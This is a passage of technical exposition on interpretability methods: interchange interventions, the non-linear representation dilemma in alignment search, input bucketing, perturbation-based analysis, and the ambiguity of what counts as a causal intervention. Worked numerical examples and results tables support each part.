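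A third adding network reaches 100% interchange accuracy even though nothing after the tested layer uses the partial sum. The layer has h1 = a + b + c and h2 = a + b − c, and the network outputs h1, so the addition is already finished there. The linear map (h1 + h2)/2 recovers the partial sum, and (h1 − h2)/2 recovers c. For the base and source above, the activations are (9, 1) and (13, 3). Swapping in the source's partial sum of 8 while keeping the base's c = 4 gives the activations (12, 4), and the network outputs 12. The map extracted the partial sum with the help of h2, which doesn't affect the output, and then wrote the new total into h1.

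Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm in this way if φ may be arbitrarily complex. The match covers all interchange interventions that use values from actual inputs. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds almost surely for transformers with random real-valued weights.
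- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and activations, in the right order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs agree with the algorithm's.

The theorem depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer retains the whole input, the swapped codes can contain everything needed to calculate the algorithm's answer. If some activation produces that answer, the inverse of φ can map the swapped codes to that activation. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as extreme overfitting, since it needs perfect information about the network. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

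Their experiments show that researchers can often learn such a map. In the first task, a small network receives four items and must answer "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. A triangle, a triangle, a square and a square give "true", while three triangles and a square give "false". The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Interchange accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps, but fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps. Whether the two comparisons seem harder to find in that layer therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

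The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50%, roughly chance, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too simple, because the first item seems to be present in the activations. The claim about "any algorithm" is only that a suitable map exists, so failing to find one does not refute it.

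The second task uses sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", which should continue with "Anna". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. Since the untrained models cannot do the task, this accuracy does not show that the algorithm explains how a network does it. The theorem does not cover these models, because its fifth assumption excludes networks that cannot do the task.

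Sutter and colleagues call the choice of map a dilemma. A linear map will miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but a map flexible enough to find all of them can also find variables that the network does not use. They know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. The same problem arose with probes, where Hewitt and Liang used random tags to measure how much a probe could learn by itself.

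### Restricting and testing the map

The usual response is to allow only linear maps. Results for the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, give some support for this. A complex map scored almost perfectly from the start, whereas the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the inference. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have done part of the task too.

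Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, consider linear alignment search both too expressive and not expressive enough. They report that earlier researchers found substantial effects with it in untrained models. In a later comparison that added control tasks, it was on average less selective than methods that do not train for the effect they measure, including the difference between averages. Some networks are also known to encode information nonlinearly, which a linear search cannot find. The third adding network is a small example of the search being too expressive, since the misleading map there was linear.

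A restriction also leaves several explanations consistent with the results, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues would call an equivalence class. For the third network, interchange interventions on the hidden layer cannot distinguish "adds a and b first" from "adds all three at once". Distinguishing them requires another intervention, such as changing h2 alone, which does not change the output.

Testing on new inputs is a more direct check for overfitting. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the coin sentences, the maps worked on held-out sentences. But interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences also used names that had not appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable. New inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in a way that would expose memorisation, which a random split may not ensure.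 Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network also helps, because if the copy scores as well, the score is not evidence of what training produced.

### Sorting inputs by whether the match holds

An accuracy between chance and 100% could mean that an algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere or entirely right for some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a method to distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They discard inputs on which the network makes mistakes, then link two of the remaining inputs if swapping activations between them gives the output the algorithm predicts in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

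Their simplest example is a language model that they trained to compute

answer = (o1 and o2) or o3,

where o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time. The model was 99.7% accurate. At one position in its seventh layer, the activation seemed to represent the final answer, but with an interchange accuracy of only about 0.78. The group that the method found consisted mostly of inputs for which "o1 and o2" is false. For those inputs the answer is simply o3, so an activation that carries o3 alone would pass as the answer.

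A calculation supports this reading. Suppose the activation encodes only o3. If o3 is true in the source, the algorithm's prediction and the network's output are both true. If o3 is false, which happens half the time, the algorithm predicts the source's value of "o1 and o2", while the network outputs the base's value. Each of these is true a quarter of the time, so they differ with probability 2 · 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/8. The expected interchange accuracy is 1 − 1/2 · 3/8, or 0.81, close to the observed value.

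Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the algorithm as a separate variable, found an activation that matched it almost perfectly, and repeated the procedure to find o1. They thus recovered the full structure from a hypothesis that initially contained only the answer.

However, high accuracy within a group can be trivial. When "o1 and o2" is true for both inputs, the answer is true whatever o3 is, so a swap cannot produce a mismatch and the agreement is not evidence about the activation. Selecting inputs on which a hypothesis works also favours the hypothesis, so the classifier has to succeed on new inputs. The method does not resolve the dilemma either, because a sufficiently flexible map would match everywhere and leave no failures to sort.

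### Tracing how a change generalises

Rozner and Shain use a method called perturbation, which doesn't require a map. They train a language model on a single example and measure how its predictions change on other examples. For instance, they might train it to write "glam" instead of "duck" in a sentence about quacking. If the model represents the animal separately from the food, "glam" should become more likely in other sentences about the animal but not in sentences about the food.

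For each test sentence, they compare the odds of the two words before and after training:

effect = log [ (p_after(glam) / p_before(glam)) · (p_before(duck) / p_after(duck)) ].

If the probability of "glam" rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of "duck" falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the effect is log(10 · 2), or about 3.0.

One experiment used the ending "-er", which turns "teach" into "teacher" and "tall" into "taller". The score is the probability that two words with the same kind of "-er" affect each other more than two words with different kinds, so 0.5 is chance. Rozner and Shain compared this score with one based on the cosine similarity of the words' activations, taken from whichever layer gave the best result.

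| Model | Perturbation, trained | Perturbation, untrained | Cosine, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.529 | 0.912 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.537 | 0.883 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.514 | 0.868 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.893 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.537 | 0.908 |

The main advantage over alignment search is that untrained models score near chance. The cosine separates the two endings at least as well, but it compares activations without testing whether they have any effect.

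Perturbation shows that the model treats two groups of examples differently when it learns, but unlike an interchange intervention, it doesn't show where the model encodes the difference or how later steps use it. The groups may also differ in more than the ending. For example, "than" often follows "taller" but rarely follows "teacher", so some of the transfer could be due to the surrounding words. Researchers would still need to test the specific predictions of a causal model of the computation.

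### Which actions count as interventions

Intervening on a variable inside a network means overwriting a number, but what counts as intervening on a variable in the world is much less clear. A defender of a causal model can use this ambiguity to excuse a failed prediction. In the rival model of the road, for example, a wet road causes rain six times in seven. The model therefore predicts rain on about 86 of the 100 days when someone hosed the road, but it rained on only 30. The defender could reply that the hosing must also have interfered with the rain, and that a proper intervention would have changed only the wetness.

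Jørgensen and colleagues present a similar exchange as a dialogue between two researchers, Omar and Sofia. Sofia predicts the result of an intervention, and Omar tries several actions. She rejects each one as the wrong intervention until the data match her prediction, and then declares her model confirmed.

Sofia is applying the mathematical definition of an intervention. By that definition, hosing counts as do(Z2 = 1) only if it makes the road wet, leaves every other variable with its usual probabilities given its direct causes, and creates no dependencies that the causal graph excludes. In the rival model, wetness is the direct cause of rain, so the second condition requires rain on six sevenths of the wet days. The hosing fails this condition, so it counts as an intervention on both wetness and rain. Any action that meets all three conditions has the predicted result by definition, so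 no experiment could refute the rival model.

The four requirements for the cholesterol example lead to this circular rule. This impossibility theorem has a short proof, and the hosing illustrates it. Suppose the hosing did count as do(Z2 = 1) in the rival model.

1. An action that counts as an intervention creates no dependencies that the graph excludes. Some intervention in the model therefore predicts the result of the hosing exactly, namely making the road wet and making it rain on 30% of days.
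2. An action with exactly the predicted result of an intervention counts as that intervention. The hosing therefore counts as this joint intervention once the model covers it.
3. Covering more interventions does not change what an action already counts as. The hosing therefore still counts as do(Z2 = 1).
4. One action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results. But the joint intervention predicts rain on 30 days and do(Z2 = 1) predicts it on 86.

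The contradiction means the hosing cannot count as do(Z2 = 1). The same argument excludes every action that changes the data in a way the model did not predict. Jørgensen and colleagues also consider a fifth requirement, that an action must give the chosen variables their intended values. They would not drop it, and it follows from the other four for actions that change the data.

### Giving up a requirement

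Giving up any one of the four is enough to make some models testable. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a rule for each case.

| Requirement given up | Example of a rule | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|
| An action with exactly the predicted result counts as that intervention | Only interventions that cut variables off from their causes count | An action that cuts off one variable but only alters how another depends on its causes |
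| One action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions | An action on several variables counts as an intervention on each | An action that changes several variables at once |
| Covering more interventions changes nothing | An action that matches no listed prediction counts as the first suitable intervention in a fixed ranking | A result that differs from that intervention's prediction |
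| Interventions create no new dependencies | Actions that create dependencies can count | A dependency that the causal graph excludes |

Each rule has a drawback. Under the second, the hosing counts as do(Z2 = 1) and correctly refutes the rival model, but the rule can also reject the true model. Suppose someone hoses the road and also seeds clouds, so that it rains on 80 days. This also counts as do(Z2 = 1), and the true model predicts rain on only 30 days, so it would be rejected. The last rule rejects too little, because it cannot refute any model with an arrow between every pair of variables, including both models of rain and wetness.

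One compromise is to count only the simplest action that sets a variable to a given value, but this gives up the first two requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate it with six places, 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Places 2 and 5 are two steps from the start, and the others are three steps away. Odd-numbered places give a reward of +1 and even-numbered ones −1. Someone normally picks a place at random, so two thirds of the choices on the left earn +1. A causal model that records only the side and the reward therefore predicts a two-thirds chance of +1 if someone intervenes to go left.

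| What counts as intervening to go left | Chance of +1 | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Any action that ends on the left, such as always choosing place 1 | 100% for place 1 | Refuted |
| The least specific action, choosing evenly among places 1 to 3 | 67% | Passes |
| The action with the fewest steps, always choosing place 2 | 0% | Refuted |
| Only actions with the predicted result | 67% | Cannot fail |

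The places, the rewards and the model are the same in every row, and only the meaning of "go left" differs. The trouble arises because the side groups together places that have different effects. Chalupka and colleagues would put places 1 and 2 in different causal classes for this reason.

A learned code is often such a summary, and it has no agreed experimental procedure. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. Developers could use human feedback or a written list of principles, and each method may also change other things about the model. Somebody has to decide whether the two methods count as the same intervention on "honesty". They think this decision is more pressing when a language model proposes experiments and a human carries them out, because the model and the human may have different assumptions about what to hold fixed.

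Causal models remain testable in practice despite the theorem, because experimenters usually settle the procedure before they see the result, which Sofia failed to do. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a favourable result for identifiability. If every possible action changes only one of the true variables, then codes that match those variables up to order and an invertible change of scale also support a valid causal model, under the rule that gives up the second requirement. However, the condition must hold for every action that anyone might take.

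They argue that causal abstraction alone does not avoid the problem. If interventions in a high-level model get their meaning from interventions in a lower-level one, those need a meaning too, which leads to an infinite regress. For a neural network, the regress can reasonably stop at the activations, because overwriting a number in a computer is a definite action. An interchange intervention then needs only a convention for what it means to set the algorithm's variables. Setting S to 8, for example, means copying the chosen activations from an input whose first two digits add up to 8. Network B could fail the test because that convention was fixed before anyone saw its output.

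Alignment search weakens this safeguard. Researchers adjust φ until the outputs match, so they choose what counts as setting S partly by whether the result agrees with the algorithm, much as Sofia chose among Omar's experiments. If they then fix φ and test it on names that the search did not use, it is again possible for the algorithm to fail.
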